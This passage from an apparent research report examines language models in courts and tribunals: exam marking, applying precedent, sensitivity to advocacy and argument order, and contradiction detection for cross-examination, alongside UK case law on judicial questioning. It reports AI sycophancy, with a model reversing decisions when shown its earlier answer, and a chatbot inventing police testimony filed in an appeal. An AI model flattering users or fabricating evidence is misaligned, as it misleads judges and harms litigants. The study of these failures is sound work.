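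GPT-4o had the answer key and the marking criteria when it marked the same papers. It still gave each paper 28 out of 30 for legal provisions, where the examiners had given zero, and scored the worst paper within five points of the best.

That is a reason for caution about *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), which also used models as markers. It tested 23 models on 74 questions from eight Brazilian exams for would-be judges, including 16 that called for a complete civil or criminal judgment. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, averaging 6.97 out of 10, while GPT-4.1 averaged 5.20 and the weakest model 1.82. Civil judgments were the hardest task, averaging only 3.89 across all the models. The four markers worked from the official marking schemes and ranked the candidates in almost the same order. Unlike GPT-4o in the Polish study, they separated strong papers from weak ones. But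 as Pires and colleagues point out, markers can agree with each other and still be wrong, and no human examiner checked the marks.

### Following the law when someone supplies it

Models do much better when the experimenter gives them the relevant law and the agreed facts. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge had decided an appeal against a war crimes conviction, closely modelled on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he aimed his help specifically at the crimes.

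The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant's character. Some subjects received an earlier ruling that no such proof was necessary, which supported the conviction, and others received a ruling that it was necessary. The defendant was either remorseful and had gone on to work for reconciliation, or unrepentant and ridiculed the tribunal. Only the precedent was supposed to affect the subjects' decisions.

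Posner and Saran ran each of the four combinations of precedent and defendant 25 times. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported it, and the rate fell by about 22 percentage points when the precedent opposed it. The defendant's character made no significant difference. The precedent had no significant effect on the human judges, but they were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant defendant. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent was against him. In that case, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, and the judges did so 40 percent of the time.

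Posner and Saran's figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly. When the precedent favoured reversal, the share of convictions that GPT-4o upheld fell 22 points from 98 percent, so it still upheld about three-quarters of them. These decisions were not necessarily mistakes, because the precedent was not binding, but Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o is biased towards agreeing with the lower court. When they told it to assess the trial judgment as a legal scholar instead of an appeal judge, it disagreed with the trial court much more often in those cases.

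They also reran the experiment on other models and settings. In 12 of the 14 comparisons, the models decided more like a group of law students than like the judges. The students had taken the same test and mostly followed precedent. The exception was GPT-4.1, which tended to do the opposite of what the precedent suggested at one randomness setting but followed it at another.

In one trial, the researchers told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks that judges look beyond the rules to fairness and consequences. It still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction every time, but now justified the result by the need to hold people accountable in modern warfare. A judge who reads persuasive reasons in a draft therefore cannot assume that those reasons produced the outcome.

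Newer models did even better in a second experiment, on a more ordinary case. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a dispute over a car accident that Klerman and Spamann had earlier put to 61 US federal judges. The injured passenger's pain and other non-financial losses came to $750,000. Kansas law at the time capped damages for such losses at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap, and the court had to choose which state's law to apply. In half of the versions, a firm rule called for the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, a looser standard called for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took this to be the state where both people lived.

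GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs, as did Gemini 3 Pro. The judges gave it in 52 percent of their decisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it in 92 percent of runs, GPT-4o in 90 percent and GPT-4.1 in 50 percent. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where both people lived, which matched the designers' answer under the looser standard but not under the firm rule.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, who had 50 minutes and no clerks. Posner and Saran doubt that the looser standard has only one right answer, so some of the "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion. The judges also applied the cap less often than the law seemed to require, perhaps because they thought it unjust to a badly injured woman. And running one model 25 times is more like asking the same person 25 times than asking 25 people.

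Still, by late 2025 the best models could apply a given rule to given facts very consistently, which is useful for drafting. The experiments did not test whether a model can find the right law, which is where the Polish papers failed. They also did not test whether it can settle disputed facts, because they supplied the facts.

Besides following precedent, a judge sometimes has to decide that a precedent does not fit the case, or that applying a rule strictly would be unjust. Posner and Saran's main reason for doubting GPT-4o as a judge is that it decided like the law students, and few people would appoint students as judges. This objection is weaker against using a model to draft, because many of the clerks who draft for judges are recent graduates. But a good clerk will sometimes tell the judge that the obvious order is wrong for a particular case. In the earlier example of the woman who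 missed a deadline, a drafter that only matched the rule to the dates would propose striking out her appeal.

### Stability when someone presents the case differently

When the law was clear, GPT-5 gave the same answers even after Posner and Saran told it that it was taking part in an experiment and should consider sympathy. Older models were less consistent on harder questions. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeatedly gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 the same legal disputes, with the randomness setting at zero. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions.

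Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how far skilful advocacy sways models that act as judges. To get hard questions, they took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote a total of 1,200 arguments. Twenty set-ups, which differed in model and amount of reasoning, then acted as judges. Each read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, and named a winner.

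Every advocate appeared at random on both sides, so if advocacy made no difference, each would win about half the time. For any pair of advocates, Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from an even split:

persuadability = |wins for A − wins for B| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If A wins 75 trials out of 100 and B wins 25, the result is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. The result is 0 if the choice of advocate made no difference and 0.5 if one advocate always won.

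Advocacy affected the results in all 20 set-ups. Averaged over every pairing, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the judging model. In the most lopsided pairing, the range was 63 to more than 90 percent. Some of this effect is desirable, because arguments should be able to change the result of a hearing. Human judges also respond to good advocacy, though Suttle and Lillis did not measure how much. But when one side in a tribunal has a barrister and the other has written her own submissions, an AI draft could favour the barrister's side for that reason alone.

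The order in which a model reads the parties' arguments should not affect who wins. Suttle and Lillis reran some of the trials with the parties and their arguments in reverse order, and the winner changed in 11 to 58 percent of them, depending on the model. The rate was 11 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 to 17 percent for GPT-5.1, 16 to 18 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 58 percent for GPT-5 nano, a small model, on its lowest reasoning setting.

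Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. When given no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer about 90 percent of the time, so ordinary variation could explain most or all of its 11 percent. This explanation is less likely for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its usual answer at least 95 percent of the time.

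Tribunals often hear from only one side, and one-sided arguments swayed large models much less than small ones. Suttle and Lillis had each model decide a case without arguments, then gave it one argument for the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer in 7 to 11 percent of trials and GPT-5.1 in 6 to 19 percent, while several smaller models did so in more than 80 percent.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11 to 18 percent of trials when the prompt contained only the new argument, but in 55 to 66 percent when the prompt also included its own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user. The model may therefore agree with a judge who disputes a draft in a chat window, whether or not the judge is right.

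In a few trials, a model's choice of winner seemed to contradict the reasoning before it. In a tribunal, the equivalent would be an order that does not match its reasons.

None of these experiments had a model draft a timetable, an adjournment or a consent order, which are the orders that supporters would start with. The instability appeared on questions that had divided senior judges, and a basic order should raise few of those. A tribunal could easily check for this instability by generating a draft twice, swapping which party's papers come first. If the outcome changes, the order probably needed more judgment than it seemed to, but even an unchanged outcome may be wrong, as GPT-4.1's was every time the firm rule applied.

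## How software finds lines of cross-examination, and how often it is right

Supporters also want software to find the points on which someone should question a witness. A line of cross-examination can start from several kinds of weakness in the evidence:

| Weakness | Example | What the software has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction between statements | A witness puts a meeting in May in one statement and in July in another | Two passages that cannot both be true |
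| Conflict with a document | A landlord says he repaired the boiler in October, but the invoice bears a January date | A passage in the statement and one in the document |
| Omission | An employee's first complaint leaves out the threat that is central to her later statement | Something missing where a reader would expect it |
| Lack of means of knowledge | An accountant describes a conversation at a meeting she did not attend | The absence of any way she could know |
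| Motive | A witness will inherit money if the appeal succeeds | A fact that may have nothing to do with the events in dispute |
| Expert's unstated assumption | A surveyor values a field as if it had planning permission | A missing step in the reasoning |

Software is best at finding contradictions and conflicts with documents, because it can compare the two passages directly. Omissions and unstated assumptions are not in the text, so the program needs some basis for determining what should be there.

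Lawyers with too much evidence to read are interested in this kind of help. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people who work in US public defence, and 16 were eager to use AI to make sense of the evidence they receive. Some thought it could help them prepare cross-examination in advance. They were more doubtful about live suggestions in the courtroom, where a lawyer cannot stop to check the output. One complained that current tools analyse facts on a "very literal-minded level" and miss how they affect the weight of the evidence.

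### From a case file to a list of questions

The software first splits the evidence into single claims. For each one, it records who made the claim, the time and place it concerns, and the page it came from. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for depositions (records of sworn testimony taken before a trial). A language model extracts each fact as a sentence that makes sense on its own, with the page and line numbers where the supporting passage starts and ends. *Cross-Examiner* (2025), a system for questioning AI models about their own explanations, breaks each sentence down further, into a subject, a predicate and an object.

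Next, the software has to choose which claims to compare. A file with *n* claims contains

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

possible pairs, so the number grows much faster than the file. Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, looked for contradictions in a local government's staff policies, which contained 1,755 clauses and therefore about 1.5 million pairs. Their program found the 25 clauses closest in meaning to each clause, using the same kind of search that retrieves past orders for a draft. That left about 31,000 pairs.

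Searching for passages close in meaning can miss contradictions, because two contradictory passages may use quite different words. Sami and colleagues therefore had a language model add a sentence to each clause explaining what it was about and whom it applied to. In a university's regulations, this raised the share of planted contradictions that the search found among the 20 closest clauses from 74 to 98 percent, but in the local government's policies the share rose only from 80 to 81 percent. The model also wrote an imaginary clause that would contradict the real one, and the program favoured clauses that resembled it. This raised the local government figure to 88 percent.

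The software then classifies each remaining pair as consistent, contradictory or unrelated. Small, fast models trained for this task can do the first sorting. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) used one on artificial legal documents, passed the likely contradictions and uncertain cases to a larger language model, and left the final check to a person.

Not every contradiction is worth asking about. Two witnesses may disagree about the colour of a car when the colour has no bearing on the case. The software must therefore be given the issues that the tribunal has to decide, so that it can rank the conflicts that affect them first.

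Finally, a language model writes the questions, each with a reference to the page that supports it. The reference matters because a model can invent testimony as well as cases. A defence lawyer in New Mexico, Stephen Aaron, used ChatGPT to summarise a trial for a murder appeal and filed a document containing made-up police testimony and witnesses, according to The News International's *ChatGPT made up police testimony in New Mexico murder appeal* (2026). The state's Supreme Court held Aaron in contempt. One precaution is to tell the model to leave a field empty if the transcript does not support an answer. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 this instruction when using it to extract sensitive topics, exhibits and earlier positions from real transcripts, to build questions for simulated witnesses.

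### A worked example

Suppose a warehouse dismisses Tom Hale for leaving a fire door open, and he complains to an employment tribunal. The only person who claims to have seen him do it is his supervisor, Helen Marsh. The hearing file contains her statement and two documents, all invented for this example:

- **Statement, page 14:** "I worked the late shift on Monday 3 March. At about 9pm I saw Tom Hale prop open the fire door and walk away. I reported it to the site manager that night."
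- **Door-card record for 3 March, page 31:** "H. Marsh: in 13:52, out 19:40."
- **Email from Marsh to the site manager, 4 March, 8:15am, page 32:** "Following up on my call last night. Tom left the fire door open on the late shift. If he goes, my nephew could start on Monday."

The software splits these into eight claims (three from the statement, three from the email and two from the card record), which make 28 pairs.

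One pair produces a good flag. Marsh says that she saw Hale at about 9pm, but her card shows her leaving at 7:40pm. Since the employer's case depends on what she saw, this goes to the top of the list, and the software might suggest these questions:

1. You were in the warehouse when you saw Mr Hale at about 9pm? (page 14)
2. Do you use your own card whenever you enter or leave?
3. Did you leave the building at any time before 9pm?
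4. The record shows your card leaving at 7:40pm. Can you explain that? (page 31)

Marsh may have a good answer. She might have gone out for a meal and followed a colleague back in without using her card. The flag is still a good one, because the tribunal needs to know what happened.

The software wrongly flags another pair of claims. Marsh says that she reported the incident "that night", but she also told the manager about it in an email the next morning. The email's opening words show that she was following up on a call, so the two claims don't conflict. The software lost that context when it split the email into separate claims.

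The software misses the sentence about the nephew. It suggests that Marsh may have wanted Hale's job for a relative, which is an obvious motive to ask about, but it contradicts nothing in her statement, so a program that only compares pairs would class it as unrelated. A language model given the whole email and told specifically to look for motives might well find it, so a tool should search for each kind of weakness separately.

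### Tests of contradiction detection

The test closest to cross-examination uses detective games. In *Ace Attorney*, the player is a lawyer who must find the piece of evidence that contradicts a witness. *TurnaboutLLM* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2025) converts 306 such puzzles from this series and a similar game into text. A typical puzzle has about six statements and 21 pieces of evidence. In one, a witness describes a shot from behind, but the victim died of a gunshot to the chest.

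The best of 12 models, DeepSeek-R1, picked a correct pair 45.7 percent of the time with the basic instructions. The models did worse as the number of reasoning steps increased and were generally weakest on questions of time or cause. Large models improved when they received the full story so far, while small ones got worse.

Every puzzle contained a contradiction, so the test did not measure how often a model would wrongly flag one in the testimony of an honest and accurate witness. Game designers also write their contradictions for players to find. The scores depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3 in *Orak* (2025), which has models play *Ace Attorney* as a game, but a game score measures something different from accuracy on separate puzzles.

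Recognising a contradiction is much easier when the facts are laid out plainly. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on 380 sets of contradictory statements about the relative positions of imaginary places. GPT-4o detected the contradiction in 15 percent of them. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, detected it in 99 percent. Yet o4-mini, one of the 12 models in the detective test, scored below 46 percent on the basic version of that test. It probably struggled there to work out which facts mattered and what followed from them.

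Sami and colleagues tested a more realistic search, using workplace rules instead of testimony. They planted 100 contradictions in the local government's policies and 50 in the university's regulations. When GPT-5.1 judged each suspicious pair of clauses on its own, it found 81 of the 100 in the policies and raised 29 false alarms. When it also received the five clauses before and after each one, it found 76 and raised 5 false alarms. The surrounding text often contained an exception that explained the apparent conflict, as the opening words of Marsh's email do.

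Sami and colleagues tried letting the model search for further evidence and having several models debate each pair, but neither approach did better than having one model read the pair once with the surrounding clauses. The extra material sometimes led the model to dismiss a real conflict for an irrelevant reason.

One shortcut is to give a model a whole document and ask for the contradictions. When Sami and colleagues tried this with two other models, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick, the models found more than 90 percent of the contradictions planted within single documents, but also produced seven or eight false flags for every true one.

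Studies differ on whether contradictions are harder to find within one document or between two. In the local government policies, the models that made the final check found 82 to 94 percent of the planted contradictions within a document but only 55 to 59 percent of those between documents. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, found that contradictions within a document were harder to detect, with models finding at most 45.6 percent of them. A tribunal therefore could not assume that a tool that is good at comparing a statement with an email would also detect contradictions within the statement.

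A model may also fail to mention a contradiction that it can detect. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested six recent models on tax cases in which some of the stated facts conflicted. When asked to work out the tax, the strongest models usually calculated an answer as if the facts were consistent, but they reported the conflict when asked to check the facts. A tribunal that uses one system both to draft orders and to flag questions should therefore ask it to look for contradictions as a separate task, because a draft that mentions none may still rest on conflicting evidence.

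### Why most flags can be false

Real contradictions are rare among all the pairs in a file, so even an accurate tool can produce mostly false flags. Statisticians call the share of real cases the base rate. Suppose a tool checks 2,000 pairs, of which 10 are real contradictions. It finds 90 percent of the real ones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest:

- True flags: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- False flags: 0.02 × 1,990 ≈ 40

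The share of flags that are real is then

9 ÷ (9 + 40) ≈ 0.18

so about four in five flags are false, although the tool classified almost 98 percent of the pairs correctly. If each flag takes five minutes to check, the whole list takes about four hours, more than three of which go on false flags. The tool has also missed one real contradiction, which will not appear on the list at all.

A file needs only 64 claims to contain 2,000 pairs, and one with 128 claims contains 8,128. If the number of real contradictions also doubles, to 20, the same tool gives 18 true flags and about 162 false ones, so only one flag in ten is real.

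Finding the last real contradiction in the smaller file would add one true flag. Cutting the false-flag rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent would remove about 36 false flags, and roughly two-thirds of the remaining flags would be real. A good system therefore retrieves likely pairs first and then checks each one in context, although it never checks a real contradiction that the search misses.

The same problem appeared when Sami and colleagues ran their system on 27 volumes of US defence department personnel rules with no planted contradictions. A vote among four models and a manual check confirmed only two of 30 candidate contradictions. One concerned whether people on a re-employment list or military spouses came first for a job. In the policies with planted contradictions, 76 of the 81 flags they counted were correct, but that count left out flags that matched a planted clause with the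 wrong partner, so it may understate the false alarms.

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) shows that a stricter check can greatly reduce false alarms when a model looks for inconsistencies in sets of rules for AI models. A plain search flagged 221 inconsistencies, of which 3 were real. When the model had to describe a concrete situation in which two rules applied and nobody could follow both, it flagged 13, of which 5 were real.

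A tool for witness evidence could work in a similar way. Before flagging a conflict, it would have to explain why both claims concern the same event and why no ordinary explanation reconciles them. However, this test could keep the tool from flagging Marsh's card record because she might have gone out for a meal, even though someone should ask her whether she did.

### Tests on transcripts and questions

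Companies already sell software that detects contradictions, but Sami and colleagues point out that no established benchmark exists for it. A tribunal choosing such a product may have little more than the vendor's claims about how many contradictions it finds and how many false flags it raises.

The *Vals Legal AI Report* provides some independent evidence on the broader task of analysing transcripts. In it, the testing company Vals AI compared four legal AI tools with a group of lawyers. Vals AI reported that on scanned and badly formatted court transcripts, the product Harvey scored 77.8 percent, 24.1 points above the lawyers, which implies that the lawyers scored about 54 percent. The result suggests that software can extract information from difficult transcripts better than busy people do, but the score does not measure how often software finds contradictions.

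Farzi and colleagues' deposition prototype comes closer to what a cross-examiner needs. It compares a machine-made summary with the list of extracted facts and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing. In one example, the summary mentioned a $10 million life insurance policy. The cited passage supported the amount but did not mention life insurance, and the prototype marked the citation as insufficient. The researchers set it up with nine depositions averaging about 3,760 lines each, but gave no accuracy figures. Nextpoint, which employs one of them, funded the work.

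The most detailed test of AI-written questions concerns what judges ask lawyers. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested models playing the justices of the US Supreme Court in 62 cases from 2024. To see whether the models raised the right issues, the researchers took 30 sections of argument and generated questions in response to each lawyer's opening statement, three times for each of the nine justices. Five of the eight systems touched on more than 60 percent of the issues that came up in the real argument. The best system, which used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, fully covered only 41 percent. The same model marked the questions, including its own.

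Zhang and colleagues also inserted ten kinds of flaw into lawyers' answers. The best models challenged seven of these kinds more than 80 percent of the time, including treating a sufficient condition as a necessary one. All the models did poorly on misused numbers and unrepresentative samples. This is a particular concern for expert evidence, which often rests on unstated assumptions about numbers and samples.

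The models' questions were also less varied than the justices', with most falling into one or two categories. When a lawyer suddenly abandoned their own case and argued for the other side, the models challenged this less than 10 percent of the time. This poor reaction to surprises matters more for live suggestions during a hearing than for questions prepared beforehand.

Evaluators often found the models' questions more realistic than the justices' own. The best system won 55.6 percent of its comparisons, counting ties as half, while the justices won 41.1 percent. But justices sometimes make procedural remarks instead of asking about the argument, and none of the evaluators had argued an appeal. Realistic questions also may not be useful for cross-examining a witness.

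### Contradictions that are not in the witness's account

Two texts can contradict each other even when the witness has not changed their story. People seldom note the time when something happens, so they later work it out from what they remember of the day. An honest witness asked twice about the same event may also give different details because the questions were different. Software that treats "about a week later" as exactly seven days will find conflicts that no careful questioner would pursue.

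Trauma can make the differences larger. A person may clearly remember a moment of violence but be unsure of the date or of what happened before it. A refugee who was raped may say nothing about it at a first interview, out of shame or because a relative is interpreting. When she describes it later, software that looks for omissions will flag its absence from the first interview.

Judges can make allowances for this. Solicitors Journal's *KS v Secretary of State for the Home Department* describes an asylum appeal in which the evidence included events from when the appellant was 17. The judge directed that he be asked one question at a time and offered him breaks. This was to help him give his best evidence, but the tribunal still dismissed his appeal on credibility grounds. A tool that writes questions for such a witness would need to follow the same direction, for example by not asking about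 two dates in one question.

The judge in that case also could not establish whether an interpreter or an online tool had translated the witness's statement, and the witness could not check the English himself. Translation can create false contradictions. A speaker may call a cousin "brother". An Ethiopian witness may give a year in the Ethiopian calendar, which runs seven or eight years behind the Western one, and seem to contradict his own passport. Two translators may choose different English words for the same original.

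ChatGPT translated a witness's letter in *AA v SOSHD*, a protection appeal that the immigration chamber of the UK's First-tier Tribunal decided on 5 October 2026. The witness, known as YR, wrote that YR and the appellant had taken part in political activities together in Egypt and that the appellant was a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood. Judge CJ Williams noticed that the letter ended with an offer to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format", according to the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in a piece also titled *AA v SOSHD*. It looked like a chatbot's offer of further help that someone had forgotten to delete.

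YR first told the judge that he wrote the letter with someone's assistance and that his daughter translated it. When the judge asked about AI, YR said that he wrote it himself in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it, and had his daughter compare the two versions. Software comparing the two answers might flag a contradiction about who did the translation. The answers do differ, but the second may be a fuller version of the first.

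Williams thought it unfortunate that the tribunal had noticed the sentence and the appellant's solicitors had not. Mr Lack, the advocate challenging YR's evidence, argued that YR's account of the appellant's political involvement went further than the appellant's own. He did not argue that the evidence deserved less weight because of the AI translation. A contradiction tool could find this kind of difference between two accounts, but a questioner would want to check the Arabic before relying on it. If YR had used a word closer to "respected" than "distinguished", part of the difference might have come from the translation.

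AI summaries can create similar problems even within one language. The UK Home Office uses GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews for its decision-makers. In a pilot, 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group, which campaigns against the tool, reports that later spot checks found a higher error rate, and that specialists checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. If software compares such a summary with what the applicant later tells a tribunal, it may flag a contradiction caused by an error or omission in the summary. The software should use the interview transcript instead, and the recording if there is one.

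*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that police statements carry the same risk. If a language model writes up an officer's account inaccurately, the officer's evidence in court may differ from the statement, and the defence can use the difference in cross-examination. A model might also write up two officers' accounts of the same incident in nearly identical words, and a cross-examiner could then suggest that the officers had colluded.

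## Who may use machine-suggested questions, and what fairness requires

Helen Marsh's door card showed her leaving the warehouse before she supposedly saw Tom Hale prop open the fire door. For Hale's lawyer, using the suggested questions about the card is ordinary preparation. A judge who has the same questions, and notices that Hale's lawyer never mentions the card, has to decide whether asking about it would mean doing the lawyer's job. In a tribunal that asks most of the questions itself, not asking could be unfair. The rules below come mainly from the UK, though courts in Australia, Canada and elsewhere follow similar ones.

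### A party's advocate

Advocates may take ideas for questions from any source, including software. But they must put their case to the witness and have a proper basis for what they suggest.

The duty to put one's case comes from *Browne v Dunn* (1893), a libel case about a quarrel between neighbours in Hampstead. Nine people had signed a paper asking the solicitor Cecil Dunn to take James Browne before the magistrates for annoying them. Browne sued Dunn, arguing that the paper was a sham. Six of the signatories testified that they really had wanted Dunn to act for them. Browne's lawyers never suggested to them that this was untrue, and had no questions for some of them, but then asked the jury to disbelieve all six. The jury awarded Browne £20, but he lost on appeal. Lord Herschell held that anyone who means to attack a witness's truthfulness must first give the witness a chance to explain,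 unless it is already perfectly clear to the witness that the attack is coming.

The duty also protects witnesses whose honesty nobody doubts. In *TUI UK Ltd v Griffiths* (2023), a man who fell seriously ill on an all-inclusive holiday sued the travel company. His expert concluded that the hotel's food or drink was the likely cause. TUI did not cross-examine the expert or call one of its own, but it criticised the report in its closing argument, and the trial judge agreed with the criticisms. The UK Supreme Court held unanimously that this had denied the man a fair trial. The court also listed seven situations in which the duty may be relaxed, such as when the point is insignificant or the expert has already had a sufficient chance to respond.

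If Hale's lawyer wants to argue at the end of the case that Marsh had gone home by 9pm, the lawyer must therefore ask her about the card while she is giving evidence. A list of conflicts helps the lawyer see in advance which points need a question. The lawyer has to ask only about important evidence that they will ask the tribunal to reject, not about every flag, many of which may be false.

The lawyer also does not have to recite a formal accusation. In *MR (Pakistan) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a man claimed asylum on the ground that he was gay. The Home Office's advocate cross-examined him but refused to put to him that he was not gay. The First-tier Tribunal judge treated his account as unchallenged, did not allow his partner to be cross-examined, and allowed his appeal. The Court of Appeal held that the judge should first have asked whether the advocate's refusal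 had caused any unfairness. The Home Office had disputed the claim throughout, so the man knew what was in issue.

Barristers in England and Wales need reasonable grounds before they make a serious allegation against a witness. The page a flag refers to might supply those grounds, but the flag alone does not. The card record justifies asking Marsh where she was at 9pm. Accusing her of inventing the whole incident to get her nephew a job would need more support, and the lawyer would have to read the email and the rest of the file to decide whether they provide it.

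The other difficulty is that the tool may be available to only one side. The law firm Weightmans, in *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026), describes insurers and lawyers as increasingly building AI into their work. People without lawyers use AI too. *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026) reports that Sir Colin Birss, the incoming head of civil justice in England and Wales, has suggested a strict page limit to help judges cope with claims that these litigants draft with AI. But a chatbot that helps someone write a claim will not help much when a witness gives an unexpected answer. Someone without a lawyer may have a good list of questions and still show Marsh the card record too early.

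The law has never required both sides to have equally good lawyers, so it would be odd to let a party have a barrister but forbid the barrister to use software. Instead of banning the software, a tribunal could offer the same tool to both parties. It is not known whether this would narrow the gap between them. Jones (2026) reported in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* that a review of AI in the justice system found that the people running it measure efficiency but not whether the technology helps people deal with their legal problems.

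### A judge in an adversarial hearing

The classic limit on judges' questions comes from *Jones v National Coal Board* (1957), in which a miner's widow sued over her husband's death. The trial judge had intervened so much that the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. Lord Denning said a judge may ask about a point the parties have overlooked or left obscure, but a judge who goes further "drops the mantle of a judge and assumes the robe of an advocate".

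Marsh's card could count as an overlooked point. EIN's *Interventions from the judge* collects later immigration cases for lawyers, and these support asking about it. In a 2004 case, the tribunal held that a judge may ask why a witness's account differs from a document, which is the question a contradiction tool would suggest. The judge should nearly always wait until both sides have finished with the witness, and should not develop a different case from the one the other party is presenting.

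In another 2004 case, *WN*, the tribunal also held that a judge's questions should be open and neutral, and should not hide their purpose so that they seem like a trap, according to EIN's *Hearings where the Home Office is unrepresented*. The suggested questions for Marsh would fail that test because they have her confirm that she was in the warehouse and uses her own card before they reveal the record. An advocate does this to block an easy excuse, but a judge should start with the difficulty by asking, "The record shows your card leaving at 7:40pm. Can you explain that?" Software for judges therefore has to write different questions from software for advocates, even when both find the same conflict.

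A judge can question a witness at length and still be fair. Tareque Hossain was challenging a finding that someone else had taken an English test for him. After the Home Office's lawyer had cross-examined him, the First-tier Tribunal judge asked questions that filled about four and a half pages of transcript, compared with the lawyer's eight. One question was why he had no receipt for the test fee, a point his lawyer said the Home Office had never raised. In *Tareque Hossain v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2024), he argued that the judge had taken over the cross-examination. According to Inner Temple Library's *Persistent questioning of appellant by judge was fair* (2024), the Court of Appeal disagreed because her questions stayed within areas the evidence had already covered and concerned the central issue of whether he had taken the test.

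The same court reached the opposite result that year in the case of Ilirjan Hima, who had applied for a residence card. He complained, among other things, that the judge had cross-examined him and had made a finding against him on a point he had no chance to address. The New Law Journal (2024) reported that the court sent the case back for a different judge to hear.

A long list of suggested questions makes it easier for a judge to intervene too much. A judge who pursued 20 flags with four questions each would ask 80 questions. In a 2005 case, the immigration tribunal treated a judge asking significantly more questions than the Home Office's advocate as a sign of excessive intervention.

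Lawyers distinguish an unfair hearing from apparent bias. A judge appears biased, in the legal sense, if a fair-minded observer who knew the facts would see a real possibility of bias. In *Serafin v Malkiewicz and others* (2020), the UK Supreme Court found that the trial judge had directed a "barrage of hostility" at a libel claimant who was representing himself, and ordered a complete retrial. It held that judges should intervene as little as possible during cross-examination, and that a good written judgment cannot make a hearing fair if the judge's interventions prevented the evidence from being properly explored.

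The court treated the trial as unfair but doubted that an observer would have seen bias. It assumed that bias means prejudice for reasons unconnected with the merits, and the judge was hostile because he had concluded almost immediately that the claim was hopeless. Martin (2020), in *Bullying, threatening and animus*, objects that almost any prejudice short of a personal attack could then count as a view of the merits. Under that definition, a judge who turned against a witness because of a list of contradictions would probably not appear biased, since contradictions are about the merits. The losing party would have to show that the hearing was unfair, which is possible if the hostility appears in the transcript but much harder if the judge listened politely after he had stopped believing the witness.

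### A member of an inquisitorial tribunal

In a benefits appeal where the claimant has no lawyer and the department sends nobody, a tribunal member who asked no questions would learn very little. Questions can also help the claimant. She may say that she walks to the shop but not mention that the trip takes 40 minutes and that pain makes her stop three times, because she doesn't realise these details matter. Finding them out is part of the tribunal's job, so the objection that the judge is acting as an advocate is much weaker here.

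In UK asylum appeals, the tribunal's guidelines for hearings that the Home Office does not attend describe the system as essentially adversarial, and the judge is not supposed to replace the missing advocate. But Scotland's Court of Session held in 2010 that a tribunal sometimes cannot fairly remain passive, particularly when the government has no representative.

A tribunal member whose job is to ask questions can still ask them unfairly. Suppose a tool finds that a benefits claimant wrote that she could not cook but later mentioned making soup. The tool does not examine the department's medical report, in which the assessor wrote that the claimant walked 200 metres easily, despite having only spoken to her by telephone. The member asks ten sensible questions about the claimant's answers but none about the report. Each question may be proper, but the tribunal has tested only one side's evidence.

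This could happen without anyone intending it. The claimant has filled in forms, written a statement and seen doctors who took notes, so there are many of her accounts to compare. She is also the only witness in the room. A tool that looks only for changes in a person's story would flag her far more often than it would flag an assessor who wrote one report.

Suggested questions must also be relevant. In *PZ v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2025), a benefits tribunal questioned a disabled claimant about his immigration history and why he had come to the UK from Slovakia. The Upper Tribunal allowed his appeal, partly because these irrelevant questions gave an appearance of bias. Software that searches a whole file for possible motives could easily suggest the same questions. His representative also complained that the judge never warned the claimant that the tribunal might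 take away points the department had already awarded. Claimants need to know about that risk before they answer questions that could leave them worse off.

### Whether the judge will disbelieve the witness in advance

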